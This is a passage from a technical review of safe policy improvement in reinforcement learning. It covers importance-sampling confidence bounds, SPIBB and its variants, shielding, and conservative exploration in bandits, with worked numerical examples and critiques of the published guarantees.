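Thomas repeated the comparison in the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), with a million trials and samples as small as five. This time the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5 per cent. The bootstrap therefore gives users an error rate close to the one they chose, but doesn't guarantee that the rate won't exceed it.

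The simulation also produces less extreme values than many real logs contain. The largest of 100,000 draws from that gamma distribution is typically about seven times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return on the mountain car was more than 1,600 times the mean. Even so, when Thomas and colleagues ran the whole procedure on the mountain car problem, it wrongly certified a policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time with every bound they used.

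The dissertation reports a more serious failure when the bootstrap is combined with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This makes the estimate much steadier but biased. With a single run, the weight cancels out and the estimate equals the baseline's return. With few runs, it stays close to the baseline's performance, so the "lower bound" is often too high if the new policy is worse. But the bound rarely exceeded the performance of both policies, so it seldom supported a false claim of improvement. An operator who allows a tolerance below the baseline has less protection, because a bound near the baseline's performance would let a much worse policy pass.

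### Evidence from advertising

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* tests a new advertising policy in a simulator of how website visitors respond to two classes of ad. Adobe's researchers trained the simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. In the simulator, visitors clicked on an ad in about 0.38 per cent of visits under the baseline and about 0.43 per cent under the new policy, an improvement of roughly 12 per cent. Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million user histories, each 20 visits long, to certify at 95 per cent confidence that the new policy was better. Even then, the guaranteed improvement was less than 1 per cent, which they say may not justify the cost of switching. Another 3 million histories raised it to about 5 per cent.

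High Confidence Policy Improvement and the dissertation also used a simulator, trained on data from a different company, which was in the Fortune 20. Thomas shortened the histories to ten visits because few people returned more than that. The baseline's click rate was 0.432 per cent and the new policy's was 0.496 per cent. With 100,000 user histories, a tenth of them from a policy that chose ads at random, the 95 per cent lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447 per cent, about 3 per cent above the baseline.

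Thomas and colleagues found no wrongly certified policies when they tested the full procedure on this simulator. But they averaged the results over only ten trials, too few to verify a 5 per cent error rate. The logs and the check on the new policies also both came from the simulator, so visitors' behaviour could not change between the two. The results show that the statistics work with realistic click rates when the assumptions hold, but they don't show that the policies would have done better on the companies' websites.

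Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, applied the bounds to logs from two banks. One log had about 200,000 interactions with seven offers, and the other had 4 million with twelve. About 20,000 and 250,000 of these interactions, respectively, came from visitors the banks had assigned to a random strategy. The researchers trained policies on the rest of the data and evaluated them on the random part. As in simulation, the bootstrap was the least cautious bound and the capped bound was the most cautious. The study reports no live trial of the resulting policies, so we can't tell whether the bounds were right.

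The banks' logs suited the method because only about 5 per cent of visits were repeat visits, so most histories were very short. Weights multiply with each visit in a history. If a new policy shows its preferred offer with probability 0.9 and the logged offers were chosen at random from twelve, one matching visit has a weight of 10.8, but three together have a weight of nearly 1,260. The study also illustrates how the choice of measure can change which policy looks better. In an invented example, one policy gets 0.5 clicks per visit and 0.5 per visitor, while another gets 0.35 per visit and 1.5 per visitor because people come back. A guarantee on clicks per visit would reject the second policy, even though it gets three times as many clicks per visitor.

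### Why long runs defeat the method

Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy chooses one of them with probability 0.9. If the baseline takes the new policy's more likely action every time, the run's weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, after 10 steps and about 127,000 after 20. The average weight is still 1, so the estimate remains unbiased, but its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. The average squared ratio at each step is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, so the variance of the weight after T steps is 1.64ᵀ − 1. The last column below shows how many runs it would take to estimate performance with a standard error of 0.01 if every run had a return of 1.

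| Decisions per run | Largest weight | Variance of the weight | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 357 | 140 | 1.4 million |
| 20 | 127,000 | 19,800 | 198 million |

In a 20-step run, the new policy would take its preferred action at every step 12 per cent of the time, but the baseline takes those same actions in only about one run in a million. A log of 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain no such run, and the estimate will then be too low. If the log does contain one, that run alone can add as much as 12.7 to an estimate that should not exceed 1. The capped bound limits how much such a run can add, so when runs are long, its error is usually to reject a good policy.

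Thomas gives an extreme case from a small grid maze with runs of up to 100 steps. One path had a probability of about 0.5 under a near-optimal new policy but only 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the baseline. More than half of the new policy's expected return came from that path, which never appeared in the log. After 4 million runs, even the steadier weighted estimates had hardly moved from the baseline's performance of 0.90 towards the new policy's 0.97.

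A cooling plant that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If the new policy were only 5 per cent more likely than the baseline to take each logged action, the weight for one day would be 1.05²⁸⁸, or more than a million. Weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it helps somewhat. In the dissertation's maze experiments, a version of this idea typically cut the mean squared error by a factor of 1.5 to 15, which is small compared with this growth in the weight.

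Part of the problem comes from importance sampling itself rather than the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls it the "curse of horizon" and describes a log collected by choosing actions uniformly at random. If there are two actions and the new policy always takes the same one, importance sampling gives zero weight to all but about one in a million 20-step runs, even though a moderately large log of this kind should intuitively be enough to evaluate any policy. It discards a run at the first mismatch, although the run may still show what many of the individual actions do. Methods that learn about each action in each state separately can use that information. One such method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which changes the baseline only where the log has enough data.

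### Actions the baseline never took

If the baseline never took some action, no logged run includes it, so the formula never divides by zero. The estimate just leaves out whatever the new policy would earn when it takes that action. Suppose the baseline always takes action A, which earns 0.6, and the new policy takes A with probability 0.7 and an untried action B otherwise. Every logged run then has a weight of 0.7, so the estimate is 0.42. If B earns 1, the new policy's true performance is 0.72.

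Thomas and colleagues prove that an estimate that is too low still gives a valid lower bound when returns cannot be negative. But the bound may be useless if the baseline is deterministic. Such a baseline takes each logged action with probability 1, so no weight can exceed 1 and the estimate for a new policy cannot exceed the baseline's average return. Importance sampling therefore cannot certify an improvement over a deterministic baseline, however much data the operator has. Weighted importance sampling is dangerous here because it can overestimate the new policy's value. In a two-outcome example, Thomas shows its estimate converging to 1 when the true value is 0.5.

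The operator can avoid this problem by making the baseline choose at random some of the time, as the two banks did. But random choices usually perform worse than the baseline, so collecting the evidence may cause a drop in performance. In Thomas's simulator, choosing ads at random gave a click rate of 0.27 per cent, compared with the baseline's 0.432. Sending a tenth of users to the random policy therefore reduces total clicks by almost 4 per cent during the experiment. The loss is temporary and the gain from a better policy can continue, but an operator who forbids any drop would have to forbid the experiment too. In a plant or a clinic, some actions may be too dangerous to try at random.

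### Reverting where the evidence is thin

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole, so a policy that is clearly better for some people can be rejected because its effect on others is uncertain. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (October 2025) lets a policy keep the baseline's choice in the uncertain cases. Its method applies to single decisions between two treatments, not to long sequences of decisions.

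The method first uses half of the training data to find the policy with the best estimated outcome, then collects all the policies that do nearly as well. If a near-optimal policy disagrees with the best one about some type of person, it is still unclear from the data which treatment is better for that type. The method turns each near-optimal policy into one that abstains wherever the original disagrees with the best policy, then uses the other half of the training data to pick the best of these abstaining policies. A small bonus for abstaining controls how readily the policy abstains. Finally, the method replaces every abstention with the baseline's choice.

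The resulting policy must still pass a test on held-out data. The test uses the estimated difference between the policy and the baseline, so it accounts for uncertainty about both, whereas comparing the policy with a fixed floor assumes the baseline's performance is known. People who would get the same treatment under both policies add nothing to the estimated difference or its noise, which makes a small, well-supported change easier to certify. The experiments used five bonus sizes, from 0 to 0.2, and allowed each of the five tests a 1 per cent chance of error to keep the total within 5 per cent.

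The method stayed within that limit in the synthetic tests described earlier, but the 2,000 repetitions included only 100 for each setting, so the error rate in any one setting is only roughly known. With at least 1,000 records, the method found improvements more often than both versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement it was compared with, and the policies it accepted gained more on average. With 500 records or fewer, simply testing the policy with the best estimate worked better. The method's test relies on a normal approximation, which puts it in the same class as the t-test. It also assumes that everyone in the data had a reasonable chance of getting either treatment and that the records contain everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

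### A certificate for bus routes

*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) returns to decisions made in sequence, here for buses that follow a fixed route but can detour to pick up passengers on request. The policy decides at certain stops whether to detour, and the reward is the number of passengers served. The aim is a policy with a "deploy-or-not certificate", which uses the same capped bound to certify that the policy will do no worse than the current one.

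Searching for the policy with the highest capped bound is slow, and small changes to a policy often leave the capped values unchanged, which gives little indication of how to improve the bound. Kang and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict the bound. They make many slightly altered copies of the baseline, discard those that behave too differently from it, and compute the bound for the rest from the log. They train the network on these examples, then adjust the policy step by step to raise the predicted bound until the policy reaches the limit on its distance from the baseline. That limit also keeps the importance weights manageable.

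In a simulated network with nine stops, average hourly ridership in the worst 5 per cent of cases was 57.1 passengers for the baseline, 63.5 for Hi-CoLA and 57.5 for Daedalus. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline method that does not certify that a new policy is no worse than the baseline, reached 62.0. With a baseline that made detours at random half the time, Hi-CoLA still reached 63.4. In another simulation, based on a real bus service through a medical district in Chicago, performance rose steadily during training.

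Hi-CoLA's certificate is weaker than the one from High Confidence Policy Improvement. Hi-CoLA uses the same log to train the network and to find the policy with the highest predicted bound, and Kang and colleagues describe no test of the final policy on runs left out of the search. This search tends to pick policies whose bounds are too high by chance, and the network's prediction adds its own error. The stated confidence of 90 per cent therefore doesn't apply to the chosen policy. The comparison with Daedalus is also uneven, because Daedalus's gain is small partly as a result of its stricter test. Holding back some runs for one final test would restore the guarantee but leave less data for training and the search.

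A log may contain very little randomness. The Chicago baseline keeps the bus on the fixed route with probability 0.99, so if a new policy detours half the time, each logged detour has a ratio of 0.5/0.01 = 50. Two detours in one run give a ratio of 50 × 50 = 2,500.

### What a small log can still answer

A log that is too small to certify a policy may still help the operator decide what to do next. Bastani and colleagues compare three goals: finding the best policy, finding one that improves on the baseline, and showing only that such an improvement exists. In their model, people fall into k types and get one of two treatments, and the baselines are treating everyone and treating no one.

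To be sure of the best policy, the data must show which treatment is better for every type. If the treatments work equally well for even one type, no amount of data can settle the question. An improving policy needs much less: one type that the treatment clearly helps and one that it clearly harms, with the baseline's choice for everyone else. A sufficient number of observations for each type under each treatment is

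8σ² ln(2k/δ) / τ²

where τ is the size of the treatment's effect on those types and σ is the largest standard deviation of the estimated effect from a single pair of observations. With ten types, σ = 1, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 192. If the effect is half as large, the number rises to about 767.

Showing that an improving policy exists can take even less data, because the evidence can be pooled across types. With a very large number of types and one observation of each under each treatment, nobody can tell which types benefit. But if noticeably more types appear to benefit than chance would produce, some of them probably do. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which one observation per type and treatment is enough to show that an improving policy exists, while the number needed to find one grows with the number of types. They prove this gap only for methods that always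 treat the types with the strongest apparent benefit first, which is a natural rule but not the only possible one. An operator who knows only that an improving policy exists has no policy to deploy, but has a reason to collect a larger log or run a controlled trial.

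## How can a learner change only what the data support?

An importance-sampling test can reject a whole policy because its effect in a few conditions is uncertain. Petrik and colleagues consider this a major limitation when a log covers some states much better than others. They instead build the baseline into the new policy, so the learner departs from the baseline only where the evidence is good. Later methods do this with simple counts and work well in small test problems, but their proofs require far more data than any of the experiments used.

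### Small steps

Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, limits how much a policy can change in one update. The learner finds a second policy that looks better than the current one, then follows it with a small probability α at each decision and otherwise follows the current policy.

The learner estimates the second policy's advantage by assuming that the current policy makes every other decision. The estimate therefore applies to runs with a single departure from the current policy. Runs with more departures may reach states where it no longer holds. If a run has ten decisions and the learner follows the second policy at each with probability α = 0.1, 39 per cent of runs contain exactly one departure and 26 per cent contain more. With α = 0.01, the figures are 9 per cent and 0.4 per cent. As α shrinks, the expected gain falls in proportion to α but the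 possible loss falls with α², so a small enough step is an improvement if the estimated advantage is real.

The hard part is estimating that advantage reliably. Laroche and colleagues point out that conservative policy iteration does this by running the real system and restarting it at will from a range of states, which an operator with only a log can't do. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, explain why small steps alone don't solve the problem for a fixed log. A learner that measures each step from the original baseline can barely change the policy, even where data are plentiful. If it instead measures each step from its latest policy, the steps add up, and it ends with the policy that ordinary learning would have produced from the same log, errors included. The size of a permitted change therefore has to depend on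 how much data supports it.

### Worst-case regret against the baseline

Petrik and colleagues start with a model estimated from the log and a bound on the model's error for each action in each state. Together, these define a set of possible environments. The method looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across this set. Keeping the baseline gives an advantage of zero in every environment, so the solution can't be worse than the baseline as long as the true environment is in the set.

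The best policy by this standard may have to choose at random. In one of the paper's examples, the data are consistent with two possible worlds, and the baseline returns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. One new policy returns 3 and 1, which beats the baseline only in the first world, and another returns 2 and 2, which beats it only in the second. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss gains 0.5 on average in each world.

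Petrik and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Even finding the worst world for one fixed policy is NP-hard, because changing the world alters the returns of both that policy and the baseline. If the learner knows exactly what the baseline's actions do, the baseline's return is the same in every possible world. The learner then only has to maximise the new policy's worst return, which takes polynomial time. The paper's practical algorithm assumes this knowledge, but the assumption can remove the protection altogether, as Laroche and colleagues objected.

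### Copying the baseline where counts are low

SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, avoids the hard optimisation by deciding in advance where the policy may change:

1. Count how often the log contains each action in each state.
2. Estimate a model from the log, using the average reward and the frequency of each next state.
3. Wherever an action's count is below a threshold N, give that action exactly the probability it has under the baseline.
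4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that reach the threshold.
5. Recompute the values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose a log contains 100 decisions from one state of a cooling plant. The baseline chooses among three settings in that state, and the threshold is 10. The last two columns show the probabilities that ordinary learning and SPIBB would give each setting.

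| Setting | Times in log | Baseline probability | Estimated value | Ordinary learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 0.45 | 104 | 0 | 0.95 |
| C | 5 | 0.05 | 120 | 1 | 0.05 |

Ordinary learning treats the estimates as exact and always picks C, based on only five records. SPIBB leaves C at 0.05 and gives the other 0.95 to B. If the estimates are right, SPIBB raises the average value from 102.8 to 104.8. If C's true value is only 60, ordinary learning averages 60, while SPIBB's policy averages 101.8 and the baseline 99.8. SPIBB's gain is still 2 points because its policy and the baseline choose C equally often, so C's value cancels out.

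Sequential decisions complicate this because the new policy may reach a state more often than the baseline did. The proof therefore treats a well-recorded action and the subsequent choices copied from the baseline as one unit. The log contains the outcomes of these units if the baseline produced it.

SPIBB can't change the policy in a state unless at least two actions there reach the threshold. If a plant's fixed rules always take the same action in a given state, SPIBB will return the rules unchanged.

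Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed version that can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. If C's estimated value were 90 instead of 120, this version would stop choosing C and always choose B. It has no proof of safety, since five unlucky records can make a good action look bad.

### Results in the worst 1 per cent of runs

In the main experiment, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite corner, where it receives a reward of 1. A move goes in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time, and the discount factor is 0.95 per step. The baseline's expected return is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. Laroche and colleagues trained policies on datasets of 10 to 10,000 runs and repeated the experiment 100,000 times.

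Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from a very large dataset. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large log may contain only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome in one example can mislead the learner. On average, the worst 1 per cent of SPIBB's runs did at least as well as the baseline, except for a slight drop with a low threshold and datasets of only ten recorded trajectories. The relaxed version of SPIBB did better still.

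A rival method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, did very well on average, but its worst runs fell below the baseline when data were scarce. It was also very sensitive to the size of the penalty. At a penalty of 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it was too cautious to approach the goal. Maximising the worst-case return did even worse than ordinary learning. It produced policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. Both rivals are supposed to include a safety test that restores the baseline if the new policy fails, but every policy failed, so Laroche and colleagues reported the results without the test.

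A second experiment used randomly generated environments with 50 states and four actions, and varied the baseline from nearly random to nearly optimal. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning did best on average and was also safe, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With a baseline that had 90 per cent of the possible advantage over random behaviour, only the two SPIBB versions counted as safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs. "Safe" allows for some loss, because Laroche and colleagues still regard performance as good after a drop of half the distance between the baseline and the best policy. With such a strong baseline, that distance is small. SPIBB is therefore most useful when the old controller is already good and the operator has the most to lose.

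For a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, the researchers replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar states the log contained. An ordinary neural-network learner produced policies that did worse than the baseline on average. With a threshold of at least 8, the SPIBB version beat the baseline even in the worst tenth of runs. The safety theorem assumes a finite set of states and exact counts, so it doesn't cover this version.

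### The data that the proof requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy falls no more than ζ below the baseline, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ) ) − G

Here |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible return, and G is the new policy's gain over the baseline according to the estimated model. The first term allows for error in the model. Rarely tried actions don't enlarge it, because SPIBB copies them. This is the main advance over the basic bound for learning from a log, which holds only if every action in every state appears at least

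N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)

times. For a problem with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and an error probability of 0.05 require

8 / (0.1² × 0.05²) × ln(2 × 25 × 4 × 2²⁵ / 0.05) ≈ 320,000 × 25.6 ≈ 8.2 million

records of each action in each state. A plant that acts every five minutes would take 78 years to log 8.2 million decisions, and this small problem has 100 combinations of state and action.

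SPIBB's own theorem sets a data requirement for fewer combinations, but requires more data for each. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) rearrange the theorem with the estimated gain set to zero. They get the same formula with 32 in place of 8, which gives 32.8 million records.

The gridworld experiments used thresholds between 5 and 100. With δ = 0.05, the first term of the theorem is about 128 at a threshold of 20 and 57 at a threshold of 100. Returns in the gridworld lie between 0 and 1, and a learned policy can do at most 0.4 worse than the baseline, so the theorem doesn't rule out any possible loss at these settings. It does show that the possible loss shrinks as the threshold rises, and that copying the baseline adds no error. But an operator who uses a threshold of 20 can't use it to claim 95 per cent confidence.

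The case for low thresholds rests on experiments with small simulated problems, where the researchers could measure every policy's true performance and see which thresholds worked. An operator with one log and one plant can't tune the threshold this way, though an accurate simulator may help.

Much of the requirement comes from the factor 2^|X|, which allows for an action that could lead to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues reduce it by rewriting each outcome as a series of yes-or-no questions, first whether the system moves to state 1, then, if not, whether it moves to state 2, and so on. The algorithm stays the same, but the requirement now grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. In the 25-state example, it falls from 32.8 million to 18.3 million. A further refinement lowers it more, but they find that a problem with 100 states still needs more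 than 10 million records per combination, which they call infeasible.

In their experiments, they therefore chose an ordinary threshold, calculated the ζ that the old theorem gave for it, and used the new bounds to find a lower threshold with the same ζ. With the lower threshold, the method began to beat the baseline in the gridworld with about half the data. However, if ζ is so large that it permits any drop in performance, matching it doesn't show that the lower threshold is safe, and the support again comes from the measured performance.

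### Softer limits and a flawed proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt: an action with 9 records stays fixed while one with 10 can take over. Nadjahi and colleagues replace the threshold with an error budget for each state. The learner may change any action's probability, but each change uses up budget in proportion to the uncertainty about that action:

Σ e(a) × |π_new(a) − π_baseline(a)| ≤ ε

Here e(a) is inversely proportional to the square root of the action's count. In the three-setting example, suppose e(a) is exactly 1/√count and the budget is 0.1. Each unit of probability moved from A to C uses 0.14 + 0.45 = 0.59 units of the budget, so the learner can move 0.17 and raise C from 0.05 to 0.22. If C is really worth 60, the new policy scores 0.17 × 40 = 6.8 points below the baseline, a risk that SPIBB does not allow.

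Nadjahi and colleagues proved that the soft version is still safe if uncertainty doesn't grow too fast from one decision to the next. The expected uncertainty about the next action must be less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the present one, where γ is the discount factor. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in very simple systems. Suppose an action appears 100 times in the data and leads to each of two states half the time. Each of those states then has about 50 records, so the uncertainty there is about 1.41 times (√2) as large, but with γ = 0.95 the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05. In tests on random environments, the team found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held throughout.

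Their corrected algorithm also requires the new policy's choices in every state to be at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by the returns that followed each action in the log. With probability 1 − δ, the new policy then performs worse than the baseline by at most εV/(1 − γ), where V is the largest possible return. The corrected version performed almost as well as the original. But the best settings in the random environments were ε = 2 and δ = 1. At these settings, the bound allows a drop of 40 times the largest possible return, and its confidence level, 1 − δ, is zero.

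Scholl and colleagues also compared methods that restrict the policy, as SPIBB does, with methods that penalise uncertain actions. Over 10,000 trials on each of two problems, the penalties tended to give better averages, while the restrictions tended to do better in the worst 1 per cent of trials, especially with little data. In the random environments, however, one penalty method had the best worst-case results once the datasets exceeded about 100 runs. An operator with a single small log therefore has good reason to prefer a restriction, but less reason as the log grows.

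### A few well-supported changes

SPIBB requires the probability that the baseline takes each action, which a hospital can't write down for its doctors. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that SPIBB's worst runs in a gridworld got worse when these probabilities had to be estimated from the log. Their own method doesn't need the probabilities for training. It considers an action in a state only if the log contains that action there at least N times and the action's average return is no lower than the state's average. A state with at least one such action is a decision point. In every other state, the method defers to the doctor or controller already in charge.

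The guarantee depends on C, the number of state-action combinations with at least N records, instead of the total number of states and actions:

ζ = (V / (1 − γ)) × √( ln(C/δ) / N )

Even if all 100 combinations in the 25-state example qualify, a tolerance of 0.1 requires only about 304,000 records of each, less than a hundredth of the figure from SPIBB's theorem. But a threshold of 50 records would still allow a drop of 7.8, which is larger than the entire scale of 0 to 1.

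The method also uses data that uncertainty penalties can discard. Suppose an action appears often but leads to hundreds of different states, each seen only once or twice. A method that penalises rare states will avoid the action. Sharma and colleagues instead average the returns of all the runs that followed the action, which may be enough to show that it is good.

Researchers applied a version of the method for continuous measurements to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. With a threshold of 50, it deferred to the clinicians more than 95 per cent of the time. It was the only method tested that was estimated to perform better than the clinicians, but the estimate was off-policy and did not come from treating patients. The continuous version also plans only one decision ahead. A short list of changes is useful in practice whether or not the bound is tight, because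 a doctor can review each one.

### When states never repeat

Counting works badly for a system that observes camera images, because the same image almost never occurs twice. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) replace counts with the prediction errors of a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation and predicts the next one and the reward. The method applies to policies that learn from fresh experience rather than a fixed log, and the guarantee for each update is relative to the policy just before it.

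A world model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about regions the current policy rarely visits. In an example from the paper, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true rewards are negative. This mistake barely affects the average error, but a policy optimised in the model goes to that region.

Delgrange and colleagues limit the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Their guarantee requires this ratio to stay below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, an action with probability 0.40 can rise to about 0.42 in one update. The possible drop in performance is then proportional to the model's average errors on data from the current policy. This approach combines the small steps of conservative policy iteration with a measured error.

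The limit is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical algorithm adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method that removes the incentive for larger changes without forbidding them. Across 57 Atari games with added randomness, the algorithm scored better overall than PPO. The scores measure how well the agents played, not how often an update made them worse. A variant that trained its policy on the world model's predictions learned in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the standard methods.

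### When the baseline is unsafe

SPIBB copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, even if the baseline's actions there are dangerous. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, a filter that removes actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. They use the log to calculate a range for the probability of each possible transition. For each action, they find the highest chance, within those ranges, of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target or of never reaching it, assuming the safest choices afterwards. The shield removes actions whose chance of failure exceeds a limit, which was 20 per cent in three test problems and 1 per cent in a fourth. It divides the baseline's probability for the removed actions equally among the others, and SPIBB starts from this altered baseline.

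The fourth problem was a maze based on Pac-Man with about 118,000 states. At every dataset size, the worst 1 per cent of 1,000 runs with the shield did better on average than all the runs without it. In most cases, the shield helped most when data were scarce.

The method requires engineers to list the unsafe states and to know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. If no action in a state meets the limit, the method allows those that come closest, and the safety guarantee no longer holds. The limit also applies to each state separately and doesn't count risks already taken, so the total risk over a run can exceed it.

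Because the shield alters the baseline, SPIBB's no-degradation bound now applies to the altered baseline instead of the original one. If the shield removes a risky action that produced much of the old controller's return, the new policy can satisfy both guarantees and still have a lower return than the controller it replaces.

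## How can a system learn in use without falling below the old one?

A method that learns from a log has to follow the baseline wherever the log has little data. A system that learns in live use can fill those gaps by trying other actions, but it may lose reward in doing so. Wu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem because their fictional company can't let an algorithm explore, given the possible loss, and the algorithm can't become good without exploring. In conservative exploration, the learner builds up a reserve of reward by following the baseline, then draws on it to try other actions. This works well in simple problems, where the guarantees have been proven. The guarantees are weaker for neural networks, and policies trained offline often get worse when they start to learn online.

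### Saving up for a trial

In a conservative bandit problem, the learner picks one option per round and must keep its total expected reward at or above (1 − α) times the baseline's. The budget is the amount by which the learner exceeds this floor:

budget after t rounds = sum of the expected rewards of the options chosen − (1 − α) × t × μ₀

where μ₀ is the baseline's expected reward per round. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.45 a round, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried option might earn nothing, which would cost 0.45. Nine baseline rounds therefore pay for one trial. After ten rounds, the learner has at least 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the floor is 10 × 0.45 = 4.5.

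The learner doesn't know the true budget, because it doesn't know what the other options earn. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, uses a cautious estimate. It builds on the upper confidence bound method (UCB), which picks the option whose reward could plausibly be highest. In each round, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each option's expected reward. The lower end is never below zero, and it is zero for an untried option.
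2. Find the option whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. Work out the budget after playing that option, assuming that every alternative earns only the lower end of its interval.
4. Play the option if this budget is at least zero. Otherwise, play the baseline.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct in every round, and the constraint then holds throughout.

This accounting can be very cautious. Suppose the only alternative earns 0.6 on average, and its observed average stays at 0.6. With δ = 0.05 and the simplest interval in the paper, which allows for noise with a standard deviation of up to 1, the lower end of the interval stays at zero for about the first 90 trials. The learner needs more than 800 baseline rounds to build up enough budget for those trials, and about 1,500 in all before further trials start to raise its estimate of the budget. It would have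 needed none if it had known the true reward, because 0.6 is above the floor.

### The price of the constraint

The obvious alternative to Conservative UCB is BudgetFirst, which plays the baseline until the budget covers the largest loss UCB is likely to make over the whole period, then runs UCB without restrictions. BudgetFirst multiplies UCB's regret guarantee by 1/(αμ₀), whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term. The table compares the guarantees for four alternatives to the baseline (K = 4) and a million rounds (n), with μ₀ = 0.5. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the relative sizes matter.

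| Method | Order of regret | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, no constraint | √(Kn) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| BudgetFirst | √(Kn) / (αμ₀) | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Conservative UCB | √(Kn) + K/(αμ₀) | 2,080 | 2,800 |

Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets the constraint whatever rewards the alternatives give must, for some set of rewards, have regret of at least a constant times the larger of √(Kn) and K/(αμ₀). When α is very small, the second term is larger, so halving α doubles the bound. The same bound holds even if the algorithm has to meet the constraint only in the last round. In their simulations, however, an algorithm with that freedom achieved low regret by exploring early, when it broke the constraint.

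A percentage constraint also lets the learner stay below the baseline indefinitely. With α = 0.1, a learner that always earned 9 per cent less than the baseline would never violate the constraint. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected total loss relative to the baseline to an amount that grows logarithmically with time, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The method benefits from a baseline that sometimes chooses each option, because baseline rounds then provide information about the alternatives.

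### Learning about several options at once

A website that treats every combination of visitor and page as a separate option would have to try each one. Kazerouni and colleagues assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the visitor's age and the topic of the page, with unknown weights. Trying one option then gives information about many others. Their algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights and chooses the most promising option only if the constraint would hold under the worst weights in the set.

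The number of baseline rounds has a proven limit that does not grow with time, but the limit can be enormous. With ten features, α = 0.1, a baseline reward of 0.5 and the other constants in the formula near 1, it is millions of rounds. A bound of this kind shows that caution eventually stops reducing reward, but a manager can't use it to predict when.

Lin and Moothedath's stricter rule requires every round to reach at least (1 − α) times the baseline's expected reward. A learner can't use reward from earlier rounds to offset a bad one, so it can never try an option that might earn nothing. It has to use what it knows about some actions to estimate the rewards of others, and can only move to actions similar enough to known ones that even their worst plausible reward is above the required minimum.

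In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon and colleagues show that most of the extra regret in practice comes from loose estimates of the budget. When they gave Conservative UCB the true expected rewards for its safety check, its regret was almost as low as that of unconstrained UCB, while the ordinary version had much higher regret.

Their own algorithm makes two changes. It estimates past performance from the total reward received, less an allowance for luck, instead of adding up a pessimistic figure for each option. When the most promising option is too risky, it looks for another promising option that is safe before it returns to the baseline. They generated 70 problems with ten options each and reported the one where their algorithm had the smallest advantage. Even there, the first change cut regret by 43 per cent, the second by 12 per cent, and the two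 together by more than 51 per cent. Regret also fell by more than half in a simulation based on people's ratings of 40 jokes, where the learner had to discover a new user's taste.

*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) removes another source of excess caution, which arises when the baseline's reward is uncertain. Suppose a new option must earn at least 90 per cent of the baseline's reward. The learner estimates the baseline's reward at 0.50 and the option's at 0.52, each with a possible error of 0.05 that comes entirely from uncertainty about demand, which affects both equally. A test that bounds the two rewards separately compares the option's lowest possible reward, 0.47, with 90 per cent of the baseline's highest, 0.495, and rejects the option. But because the two errors are equal, the option's reward is always at least 0.065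 above the required level. Cheng's method bounds the difference directly, and in experiments it returned to the baseline much less often.

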